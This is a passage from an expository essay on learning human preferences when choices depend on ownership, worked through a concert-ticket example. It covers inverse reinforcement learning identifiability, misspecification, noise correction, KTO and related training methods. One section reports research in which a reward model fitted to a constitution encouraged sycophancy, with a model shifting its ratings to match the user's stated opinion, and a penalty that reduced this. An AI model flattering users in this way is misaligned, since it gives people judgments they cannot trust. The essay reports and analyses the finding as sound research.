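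Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with the same proportions to show that a more detailed reward model can fit worse in one respect. They split the model's avoidable error into two parts. More detail reduces the part that comes from treating different responses as the same, but it can increase the part that comes from cycles no single score can fit, because it exposes more of those cycles. In their experiments on three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Dong and colleagues study disagreement between annotators, but the arithmetic also applies to ownership. In the swap example, the developer needs a record of who owned what, and a larger model would not replace that record.

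With that record, the reward model can fit both groups in the ticket case, at +2 for owners and −2 for choosers, but the developer still has to work out which option is better for the user.

### Two users with the same answers

Two hypothetical users, Ana and Ben, each own a ticket and have the prices above. Their answers also have the same noise, so Ana is as likely as Ben to give any particular answer to a question.

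Owning the ticket makes Ana reluctant to sell it, but she wouldn't miss it once it was gone. The evening is worth $40 to her, so selling for $60 would leave her $20 better off. Ben also values the evening at $40, but he correctly expects that parting with the ticket would bother him as much as losing another $40, so selling for $60 would leave him $20 worse off. The assistant should therefore sell Ana's ticket and keep Ben's, but it can't distinguish the two owners by their choices.

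The algebra shows where the information is missing. Let v be the ticket's value as a pure gain ($40) and λ the degree of loss aversion (2). An owner's chance of keeping the ticket is σ((λv − 60)/10). Now let π be the normative weight, meaning how far the extra reluctance counts as part of the owner's welfare, from 0 for a bias to 1 for a real preference. Selling for $60 changes the owner's welfare by

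60 − v − π(λ − 1)v = 20 − 40π dollars.

The right action changes at π = 1/2, so it differs for Ana, whose π is 0, and Ben, whose π is 1. But π does not appear in the formula for the owner's choices, so we cannot learn it from any number of choices. Economists can at least separate the parameters they can estimate from the normative judgments they cannot. Reck and Seibold (2026) do this for German workers' retirement decisions, expressing the welfare effects of a policy in terms of both.

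Watching Ana and Ben in more situations won't help the assistant tell them apart as long as Ana wrongly expects parting with things to hurt and bases all her decisions on that forecast. Ben, who knows that parting with things hurts him, might refuse a free ticket that he would have to give back the next day. Ana may refuse it too, because she expects the same pain.

A third user could have the same prices as Ana and Ben if the ticket is really worth $80 to them but they underrate it until they own it and think about the concert properly. Like Ben, this user should keep the ticket, but for a different reason, because their mistake is in how they answer the question about choosing.

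### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

The ticket is an instance of a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is everything that turns values into actions, including reasoning, biases and slips. They make the task as easy as possible by assuming the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

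Even so, the user's behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Any reward function, such as one on which the user hates both concerts and money, can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the user's actual behaviour. The pair predicts every action correctly. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function would be at least half the worst possible shortfall.

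The obvious reply is that such a planner is absurd, and that a sensible learner would prefer simpler explanations. Scientists use this principle, known as Occam's razor, to choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

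- The person values nothing and just follows a fixed rule.
- The person values doing exactly what they do in each situation, and does it perfectly.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Some explanations of a user's behaviour, each pairing a reward function with a planner that turns it into actions, are only a few lines longer than a description of the behaviour itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward function must reproduce the behaviour. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. A learner that favours simplicity therefore can't tell a user who pursues their values from one who holds the opposite values and consistently acts against them.

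Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs. They present this as a conjecture and support it with evidence that people disagree about what counts as irrational. The conjecture seems plausible, but even if it were false, the sign reversal would be enough to make a simple preference for short programs fail.

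Scientists can usually ignore the difference between two theories that make all the same predictions, but *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay that discusses the theorem, points out that this does not hold for theories about preferences. Two accounts of Ana's values may predict the same behaviour, but an assistant will sell her ticket if it acts on one and keep it if it acts on the other.

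Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand that Bob could beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These motives are opposites in this hand. An observer could distinguish them by reading the program running in Alice's head, if that were possible and the observer knew what each part stood for. In everyday life we would look at how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting what we saw would already require many assumptions about people.

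### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

People make sensible guesses about each other's values, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A developer has to build some of these in because they can't be learned from observation alone.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, consider three assumptions a developer could make. The first is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which is not enough by itself because the sign reversal still fits the person's choices. The developer can add either that the person is close to optimal or that the developer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network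 to imitate the planning of simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, then used it to infer the agents' rewards in a navigation task. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt the inferred rewards far more than learning the bias helped. A modern network would probably do better, but it would need the same assumptions.

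Assuming that people are close to optimal rules out Alice, the consistently terrible player, but how it treats Ana and Ben depends on the reward function's inputs. If the reward function can depend on what the user started with, the assumption favors Ben's explanation, because he makes no mistakes. The learner will then treat every stable reference effect as a real preference. If the reward function can depend only on final outcomes, Ben's explanation is impossible and someone must be making a mistake, but the assumption doesn't identify which choice is wrong. If the ticket is worth $40, the owner who refuses $60 loses $20, and if it is worth $80, the chooser who takes $60 also loses $20. A developer who chooses the reward function's inputs has therefore partly answered the moral question, perhaps without noticing.

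Tasks with known rewards look more promising, but they are hard to find for the endowment effect. The clearest case is the redeemable tokens from the mug experiments, which produced essentially no endowment effect. A learner calibrated on tokens would conclude that its user had no loss aversion and would then treat the $80 selling price as the user's true valuation. Oprea's deterministic mirrors also have known payoffs, and people behave as if they were loss-averse there. The mirrors may be a good guide to mistakes in evaluating complicated gambles, such as failing to calculate an average, but a user who refuses to sell a concert ticket isn't making that kind of mistake.

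Economists have also tried assuming that people who answer consistently across frames reveal what they want. *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects* shows how such assumptions can identify the preferences of consistent choosers, and illustrates the method with data on automatic enrolment. Suppose that the 88% and 12% in the ticket case describe different users instead of one user's chances, and that ownership never makes anyone keener to sell. Then 12% of users prefer the ticket under both questions, 12% prefer the cash under both, and the other 76% follow the frame. Half of the consistent users want the ticket. To apply that figure to the other 76%, the developer would need to know how people's tastes relate to their sensitivity to the frame. The method also works better for arbitrary features of a choice, such as a default, than for ownership, which may give Ben a reason to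 choose differently.

### The cost of a wrong model of the user

Even after the developer settles these questions and chooses a model of how people's values produce their choices, the model will still be inaccurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem misspecification and distinguish it from the ambiguity that remains even when the model is exactly right. The case of Ana and Ben illustrates the ambiguity. An assistant that assumes a λ of 3 for a user whose λ is 2 has a misspecified model.

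It is hard to measure how much harm a wrong model of bias does when learning real people's preferences, because experimenters have no independent record of what their participants want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people and chose their rewards themselves. They found that treating a biased person as rational apart from random noise could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Modelling the right type of bias worked better than assuming rationality, even when the assumed strength of the bias was slightly wrong.

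They also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the observer models the bias correctly. In one of their examples, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not they like speed, so an observer learns nothing about their taste. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake in a bad place, while one who doesn't stays in lane. In small random environments, seven of the eight biases they simulated, all but the one modelled on prospect theory, were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength.

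Loss aversion could still make a single sale more informative. When λ is 2, each extra dollar of value raises the user's selling price by $2, so for an assistant that knows λ, the same noise in the price causes half as much error in the estimated value. If the assistant wrongly assumes that λ is 1, it takes the $80 selling price as the ticket's value and overestimates by $40. But both calculations treat $40 as the true value, which is correct for Ana but wrong for Ben. Similarly, Chan and colleagues could call loss aversion irrational because they had left it out of the simulated people's rewards.

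More worryingly, a tiny error in the model of human choice could produce a huge error in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that this can happen when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward differs from the learned one by more than half the maximum possible squared distance. The construction is contrived, because the person departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

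Hong and colleagues also give a condition, strong log-concavity, that excludes such cases. Roughly, as an option's reward rises, the chance of choosing it must change smoothly and must not fall and then rise again. When this condition holds, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error. Their simulations agreed with this, as did data from ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game and tended to misjudge gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the model got closer to how the players behaved.

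In the ticket case, small errors in the assumptions cause small errors in the estimated value. If the developer believes that every answer comes from a chooser but 5% come from owners, the estimated value of the ticket rises from $40 to about $43. If the assistant assumes that λ is 1.9 instead of 2, it divides the $80 selling price by 1.9 and gets $42.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for decisions that unfold over time. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and use a poor measure of the distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward gives a function that is far from the original by that measure but leads to the same decisions, while two functions with tiny rewards can be close together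 and lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank possible courses of action, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means identical rankings.

By this measure, assuming the wrong amount of noise is harmless because it changes the size of the learned rewards but not their ranking. An assistant that used a noise scale of $20 instead of $10 would still rank keeping above selling. But if the assistant makes any error, however small, about how much people discount the future or how actions lead to outcomes, there is no guarantee that the distance is below 0.5. At a distance of 0.5, the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

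Suppose, for example, that the learner assumes a reward next week is worth 0.90 of the same reward today. It can add a bonus of 900 points for entering some situation and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving it a week later. These cancel out, so the predicted behaviour stays the same and the data can't rule them out. But if the true figure is 0.91, the penalty outweighs the bonus by 10 points. The learner could have chosen a bonus and penalty a million times larger, and the difference would then outweigh everything the person cares about.

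These are worst cases, and a learner that avoids unnecessarily large rewards would probably escape many of them. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions that a learner may consider, though the restriction must not exclude the true one. Hong and colleagues used a similar restriction in their experiments, where the learner had to find only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. A reward model built on a large language model is far less restricted, so their reassuring results may not apply to it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis of ambiguity to agents whose impatience doesn't follow the standard formula, as people's often doesn't. None of these papers gives a bound for errors about a person's reference point.

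### Intervening instead of watching

The studies so far mostly treat the person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead infers the preferences of someone who is still learning how to get what they want. This could help if ownership misleads people only until they gain experience, as the behavior of experienced traders at the sports-memorabilia show suggests. The assistant could then give more weight to a user's later choices. But if a user's reluctance to trade never faded, the assistant couldn't tell from choices alone whether it was a preference or an effect of ownership.

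Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a bias that doesn't fade. Their simulated user repeatedly picks from several options, each with a fixed probability of success, and gradually comes to favour those that seem to work. An observer sees only the picks. Suppose the user always recognises a success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will then seem to succeed 70% of the time. The user's picks have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose options really do succeed that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer cannot tell the two users apart, however many picks they see, and the statistical classifiers they trained on the picks did no better than guessing.

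The observer could then intervene by forcing an option to fail several times in a row. This can reveal confirmation bias, in which users who already believe in an option tend to discount its failures. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types of user reliably. A gentler version, which interfered only when users chose the option themselves, took 27 rounds but imposed about 40% fewer failures on unbiased users. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. It is still an open question whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

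The researchers did not test the method on people. They acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive many real users away, and say that systems should never fabricate outcomes. An assistant would be fabricating outcomes if it told its user about imaginary ticket buyers to see how the user reacted.

For ownership, a milder intervention is the natural one, which is to repeat the mug experiments with tickets. That would measure how much ownership changes people's answers, but it can't separate Ana from Ben, because they respond to ownership identically. Biechy and colleagues can call their user biased because each option has a true success rate that the user gets wrong. The corresponding fact about Ana is that she won't miss the ticket, but this shows only in how she feels after a sale, not in what she chooses. The assistant could ask her a month later whether she regrets selling. To learn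 from her reply, it would have to assume that she reports her regret accurately and that the question's own framing doesn't affect her answer.

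## Learning algorithms that model, copy or suppress reference effects

Developers have to decide how a training algorithm treats an owner's refusal of $60 before follow-up surveys can show whether their users resemble Ana or Ben. Each of the main approaches makes a different assumption about what the refusal means.

| Approach | View of the owner's refusal | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
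| Noise correction | A preference for the cash, wrongly recorded | Features that make a wrong record likely |
| Prospect-theoretic inference | A modest value that loss aversion has magnified | The reference point |
| Prospect-theoretic training | An example of good behaviour, like any other | Labels, and weights for good and bad examples |
| Invariance penalty | A reaction to something that should make no difference | A list of such things |

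### Contradictions as label noise

The simplest way to handle contradictory labels is to assume that some of them are wrong. Many methods assume the same error rate for every comparison, but Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the rate vary. In their model, an annotator first forms a preference in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes. Something external, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, then reverses the label with probability ε. If p is the probability that the annotator's true preference agrees with the recorded label, then

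P(recorded label) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Training maximizes this probability, whereas the standard method maximizes p. The algorithm estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, how improbable their wording is under the language model, and how close their current rewards are. It uses these measures on the assumption that people are more likely to mislabel long, difficult or closely matched responses. When ε is 0.5, the label has no influence on training, and when ε is higher, the algorithm learns the opposite of the recorded preference. Xu and colleagues prove that if ε is correct, training on the corrupted labels leads to the same result as training on clean ones.

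They tested the method by deliberately reversing labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. With 40% of the labels reversed, a small model trained with DPO identified the better response in 52% of test pairs, hardly better than guessing. The corrected version reached 71%. On the original labels, the correction raised accuracy from 68% to 73%, but an AI judge rated the resulting model's answers no higher than before. The artificial reversals followed the same kind of formula that the correction fits, so we can infer little from the 71% about how well the method would handle real annotators' mistakes.

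As it stands, the method can't help with the ticket, because none of its features records who owns what. Suppose a developer adds ownership as a feature. In the earlier figures, 88% of owners and 12% of choosers prefer the ticket to $60. If the choosers' answers are accurate, p is 0.12 for the ticket, and an ε of 1 for owners reproduces their 88% exactly. If the owners' answers are accurate, p is 0.88, and an ε of 1 for choosers reproduces their 12%. The two explanations fit the figures equally well but lead to opposite actions. The proof can't be used to choose between them, because it applies only once ε is correct.

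Noise correction therefore suits a mistaken tap or a slider that nobody moved, but not the ticket owner's deliberate refusal.

### Inferring the values beneath loss aversion

A developer who believes that prospect theory describes how people choose can put it into the model of the user, then look for the values that would produce the user's choices. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use the value function

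v(y) = k₊(y − y₀)^ζ₊ if y > y₀

v(y) = −k₋(y₀ − y)^ζ₋ if y ≤ y₀.

This is the prospect theory curve with the reference point y₀ written out. When the exponents ζ₊ and ζ₋ are equal, the ratio k₋/k₊ corresponds to λ. With exponents below 1, the curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, which causes problems for gradient-based learning algorithms. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore also use a version that adds a small constant to the distance from y₀, which keeps the slope finite and barely changes the shape.

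Their simulated person learns by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of how good each action is. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares each step's outcome with the estimate and adjusts the estimate in proportion to the difference. Here v is applied to the difference first, so a disappointment can change the estimate more than an equally large pleasant surprise. The observer sees only the person's actions and adjusts the k's and ζ's until the model's choices match them.

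In a simple navigation task, the most likely routes under the inferred models matched those of the simulated people who had supplied the data. The routes still matched when the observer assumed a curve of the wrong general shape, although the average error in the predicted choice probabilities rose from 0.015 to 0.054. In another test, simulated passengers decided whether to accept a ride at the current price or wait for a better one. The prices and travel times came from Uber's records for Washington, D.C.

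The method doesn't solve the ticket case, because Ratliff and Mazumdar supply the rewards and learn the shape of the curve, whereas the assistant needs to learn the rewards. They also don't learn the reference point, which they set to zero in their experiments. Since v applies to the difference between the outcome and the running estimate, a reference point of zero assumes that people compare outcomes with what experience has taught them to expect. That theory is reasonable, but the algorithm didn't infer it from data, and the mug experiments of Heffetz and List gave it little support.

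In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) inferred rewards from simulations of two people leaving a room by different doors while trying not to collide. From 100 pairs of journeys, their algorithm estimated how much each person valued each part of the room, how strongly they distorted probabilities, and how many steps ahead they reasoned about each other. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a method that assumed people were neutral about risk. That method also ignored the limits on people's strategic reasoning, so the improvement can't be attributed to prospect theory alone.

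Tian and colleagues fix the reference point at zero and require every reward to be at least 1, partly because their proof that the algorithm converges depends on this. Every outcome is then a gain, and the loss-aversion coefficient λ drops out of the calculation, so loss aversion can't explain any of their result. The experiment shows that an observer can recover rewards from people who misjudge probabilities, at least when the observer knows the form of the misjudgment, but it doesn't test whether this is possible with loss-averse people.

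In the ticket case, the choice of reference point can change the estimate of the ticket's value by a factor of four, even if the assistant knows that λ is exactly 2. Suppose the user finds $80 exactly as good as the ticket. If the user thinks of the ticket as theirs, selling means losing it, so its value as a pure gain is $80 divided by 2, or $40. If the user thinks of neither the ticket nor the money as theirs, the value is $80. If the user listed the ticket last week and has already planned how to spend the $80, keeping the ticket means losing that money, so the value is $160.

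An assistant with access to the user's inbox could make an informed guess at the reference point, since it would see the listing and any plans for the money. It could also check which reference point best predicts the user's other choices, though different combinations of λ and reference point often predict the same prices. Measuring λ separately with gambles would help little, because in the general population that measure hardly predicts the gap between people's buying and selling prices.

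Even if the assistant guesses correctly and arrives at $40, it has assumed that loss aversion isn't part of what the user values, which is right for Ana but wrong for Ben.

### Prospect theory as a training objective

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use prospect theory to train a language model rather than to infer anyone's values. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains the model to produce responses that would score well on a value function shaped like a human one. It needs only a label of good or bad for each response, which is cheaper to collect than a comparison.

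The derivation starts with a substitute for reward. Ideal RLHF training multiplies the original probability of each response by an exponential function of its reward, so the change in a response's probability shows what reward the model is acting on. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the implied reward of response y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π_ref is the probability under the original model and π is the probability under the model in training. A response that has become twice as likely has an implied reward of 0.69, and one that has become half as likely has −0.69.

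The reference point z₀ is the average implied reward of the responses that the current model would write. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model has drifted from its original version. Generating new responses at every training step would be slow, so KTO estimates the average from a small batch of existing examples. It pairs each prompt with the next example's response, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If the ticket question were paired with a recipe for soup, z₀ would depend partly on how much training had raised or lowered the probability of the model giving that recipe as its answer.

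The third ingredient is the value function. Prospect theory's exponents make training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replace them with the logistic curve σ, which also flattens out for large gains and large losses:

v(x, y) = λ_D σ(β(r(x, y) − z₀)) if the label is good

v(x, y) = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r(x, y))) if the label is bad.

Here β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U are separate weights for desirable and undesirable responses. Training minimises the average loss, which is λ_D − v for a desirable response and λ_U − v for an undesirable one.

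Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1, and a good response has an implied reward r of 5 when the reference point z₀ is 2. Its value is σ(0.3), or 0.57. If the model becomes more likely to write everything in this style, so that r rises to 7 and z₀ to 4, the value stays at 0.57. If r rises to 7 while z₀ stays at 2, the value rises to 0.62. Training with this reference point therefore rewards the model for learning what is good about this response in particular.

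#### Loss aversion in KTO

Both weights are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend changing them mainly to correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. They advise keeping the total weight of the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones, which slightly favours gains. With ten bad examples for every good one, λ_U (the weight on each bad example) would be 1 and λ_D (the weight on each good one) would be between 10 and 15. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters most, they suggest giving losses more weight than gains.

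Unequal weights would not quite reproduce loss aversion either, because they depend on a response's label and not on which side of the reference point it falls. During training, a response labeled good can have an implied reward below z₀. In prospect theory that would be a loss, but KTO still gives it the weight for good responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues point this out and leave a more faithful version for later work.

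#### Benchmark results

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Human judges preferred the KTO model's response to the dataset's response 73% of the time, and the DPO model's 62% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues also altered parts of the method to see which mattered. They trained one model on UltraFeedback and tested it on BBH, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

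| Version | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| KTO with default settings | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| No reference point (z₀ fixed at 0) | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| A curve that bends the same way for gains and losses, as in DPO | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| A straight line | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| Bad responses weighted double | 30.5 | 47.0 |
| Good responses weighted double | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 |

Removing the reference point lowers KTO's score by 3.6 points on BBH and 4.0 on GSM8K, but makes almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares open-ended answers (12.5 against 12.1). The shape of the curve matters more. The version closest to human loss aversion (λ = 2), which gives bad responses double weight, loses 22 points on BBH. That would be odd if KTO succeeded by imitating human loss aversion.

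### Why good scores don't show a correction

Nobody measured human reference effects for KTO, although its name and derivation suggest that it accounts for them. Its reference point z₀ is computed from the language model and a batch of text, so it contains no information about what an annotator owned, expected or hoped for. If two annotators judge the same response and one of them wrote the draft it replaces, KTO still uses the same z₀ for both. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text.

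BBH and GSM8K can't show whether a model has learned its annotators' reference effects, because their questions have correct answers that don't depend on what the person answering owns. The test with human judges is more relevant because it shows that people like the results, but judges who share the annotators' reference effects would also like a model that had learned those effects.

A simpler explanation for KTO's success is that it is robust to bad data. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example has little influence if its implied reward is very high or very low, because the logistic curve is nearly flat far from the reference point. They suggest that this protects the model from mislabelled examples, at the risk of ignoring some that are difficult but correct. If a response is labelled good but the model assigns it a very low probability, the label may be wrong. If this explanation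 is right, KTO has more in common with noise correction than with a theory of ownership, and we would expect the large drop in BBH score when the curve is replaced by a straight line, which never flattens.

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a wider family that they call human-aware losses, and prove that DPO belongs to it too. In DPO, the reference point is the response that the annotator rejected. Membership depends only on the form of the loss equation, so it doesn't show that an algorithm represents how people feel about gains and losses.

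#### Preferences do not fix the values

One of the paper's theorems shows why comparisons could not have supplied the missing information. Suppose a reward model scores keeping the ticket at 1 and selling it at 0, and the reference point is 0.5, so keeping is a gain and selling is a loss. Adding 2 to both scores makes them 3 and 2, both gains. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choices in each case, with 73% keeping the ticket, and training produces the same assistant. But with β at 1, the value of keeping rises from 0.62 to 0.92, and the value of selling rises from 0.38 to 0.82.

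Comparisons therefore can't show whether someone experiences a choice as one between a gain and a loss, as a seller does, or between two gains, as a chooser does. The theorem assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the scores change, which makes sense when the reference point is something like owning a ticket. If the reference point were the average score for that prompt, it would also rise by 2, and the values would stay the same.

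#### Contradictory answers in KTO

KTO can also make the problem of pooled answers worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when annotators disagree about two responses, each KTO update with equal weights makes the majority's choice relatively more likely, whereas DPO can end up favouring the minority's choice if the original model strongly preferred it. They present this as an advantage, which it is when the minority labels are mistakes.

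In the ticket case, the developer's mix of questions determines which answer has the majority, and so whether KTO trains the assistant to favour keeping the ticket or selling it. DPO stops increasing the difference in implied reward once it reflects the size of the majority, but KTO's loss always falls a little further if the majority's choice becomes more likely. This effect weakens as the difference grows, and developers normally stop training long before the difference becomes extreme.

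#### Related methods

Later work has kept KTO's form and, like KTO, has not tied it closely to measured preferences. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) adapt KTO to control tasks, where annotators label short stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe. Their reference point is the average score of the recorded behaviour under the current policy. They describe the weights for safe and unsafe examples as reflecting loss aversion, but set them from the number of examples of each kind and a tuning parameter.

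*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds probability distortion, the part of prospect theory that KTO left out. In an example from the paper, someone has a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100, but weighs them as if the chances were 50% and 30%. Liu and colleagues argue that a model should learn from responses in proportion to how likely people feel those responses are.

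In practice, this changes an existing training method in two ways. The algorithm regularly replaces the original model in the formula with a recent version of the model being trained. It also limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each word or word fragment, with different limits for increases and decreases. Similar limits, known as clipping, are common in reinforcement learning, where developers introduced them to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary clipping is a special case of their scheme.

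Training usually works better when the model keeps writing new responses for evaluation than when it learns from a fixed dataset. In tests of following instructions, models trained on new responses beat a leading model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as those trained on a fixed dataset. With the Humanline changes, the fixed dataset worked equally well, provided that the model already gave the dataset's responses a fairly high probability. In mathematics, the changes let developers collect new responses up to 64 times less often without losing performance.

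It is less clear whether this has much to do with human perception. Liu and colleagues say they have no access to anyone's perceived probabilities, and they assume that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary prizes. The gains would look the same if the changes merely made training more stable. The method also does not change the reference point.

### Penalising a response to a named frame

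Developers can train a model to ignore any feature of a question that they have decided should make no difference. The most developed example is *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), by Gaebler, Isley and colleagues. They started with the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a document about how the models should behave, and used an AI model to turn it into 329 criteria. A language model scores each response on the relevant criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. They set the initial weights by fitting the sum to an AI model's rankings of responses, and a developer can then inspect and change them.

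One criterion is sycophancy, meaning that a model changes its judgment to suit the user. A grader can't detect this from a single response, because praise for a good poem may be sincere. Gaebler and colleagues therefore let the grader remove the user's opinion from the prompt, obtain a new response and check whether the judgment has changed. This directly tests description invariance in the AI system instead of the annotator.

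For one of the three language models studied, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward encouraged sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it. This problem would not have been visible in an ordinary reward model. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the weight with a penalty, used the new reward to select responses, and trained the models on the selected responses. They then asked the models to rate texts out of five after the user had expressed either liking or dislike for them. The stronger the penalty, the smaller the difference between the two ratings. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also shrank for written arguments. It didn't disappear, partly because the grader sometimes scored sycophancy wrongly.

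Gaebler and colleagues also tried limiting what the reward could learn. They added gender stereotypes to the labels for a task in which a model recommends one of two jobs. Standard reward models learned the stereotypes and passed them on, even to film recommendations. Rewards built from the criteria passed on very little. One criterion covers treating men and women differently, but it doesn't record which of them benefits, so the reward can't use it to favor the stereotype. The reward could still learn some of the stereotype from other criteria that happen to correlate with it.

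This is stronger evidence than KTO offers, because the researchers named an effect, measured it, and showed that their intervention reduced it. However, they tested only a few of the criteria, and any behaviour missing from the list stays outside the developer's control. They also only selected from fixed sets of responses, and a model optimised more strongly for its score might exploit the criteria.

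A developer could apply a similar criterion to the ticket by checking whether the assistant's advice would change if the user didn't already own it. Penalizing such changes would make the assistant more consistent, but it wouldn't determine what the assistant should recommend. An assistant would pass the test if it always advised keeping the ticket or always advised selling it. Similarly, a model that rated every poem three out of five would show no sycophancy, but its ratings wouldn't reflect the poems' quality.

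The same gap appears if the developer applies the penalty to a Bradley-Terry reward model. A very strong penalty forces the model to use the same score difference for owners and choosers, and the best difference is the one that fits their pooled answers. The model no longer responds to ownership, but its recommendation still depends on how many owners the developer asked.

Someone also has to decide which features belong on the list. Gaebler and colleagues tell the grader to remove signs of the user's opinion while preserving whatever is relevant to the task, and they accept that their method can't settle which priorities a model should have. Whether a user likes a poem has no bearing on how well it is written, but it does matter if the user is choosing a poem to read at a wedding. Ownership is harder to classify. Ana should take the $60 whether or not she already has the ticket, so a penalty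 for treating the two situations differently would at least allow the right advice. Ben should take the $60 if he is choosing between a ticket and cash, but refuse it if he already has the ticket, so an assistant that must give him the same advice in both situations will be wrong in one of them.

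## Whether reference dependence is a mistake or part of what people value

An assistant needs a view on whether an owner's reluctance to sell counts as part of the owner's welfare to work out that it should sell Ana's ticket and keep Ben's. Economists face the same question when they advise governments on whether to defer to choices that depend on a reference point or correct for them.

### The argument for a mistake

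Someone who regards the endowment effect as a mistake can argue as follows.

1. An owner who could sell a ticket for $60 and a non-owner who could have either a ticket or $60 face the same final outcomes.
2. Welfare depends only on final outcomes.
3. The same person keeps the ticket in one case and takes the money in the other.
4. So at least one of the two choices is a mistake.

The conclusion also holds only if one outcome is better than the other, since choosing either of two equally good things is not a mistake. The ticket and $60 are probably not equally good, because if they were, the owner should prefer $70 to the ticket, yet the owner would refuse $70 too. But some philosophers hold that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Adding a small bonus to one of them does not necessarily make it the better option. Someone with no firm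 view of how a concert compares with money could then keep the ticket or take the cash without making a mistake.

Some pairs of choices are harder to excuse. Suppose the user with a choice price of $40 and a selling price of $80 chooses $45 over a concert ticket on Monday. On Tuesday a friend gives the user a ticket to the same concert, and the user turns down $75 for it. The user ends up with a ticket and $45, but taking the ticket on Monday and selling the spare on Tuesday would have left the user with a ticket and $75. If only final outcomes matter, the two choices together cost the user $30, however much the concert is worth.

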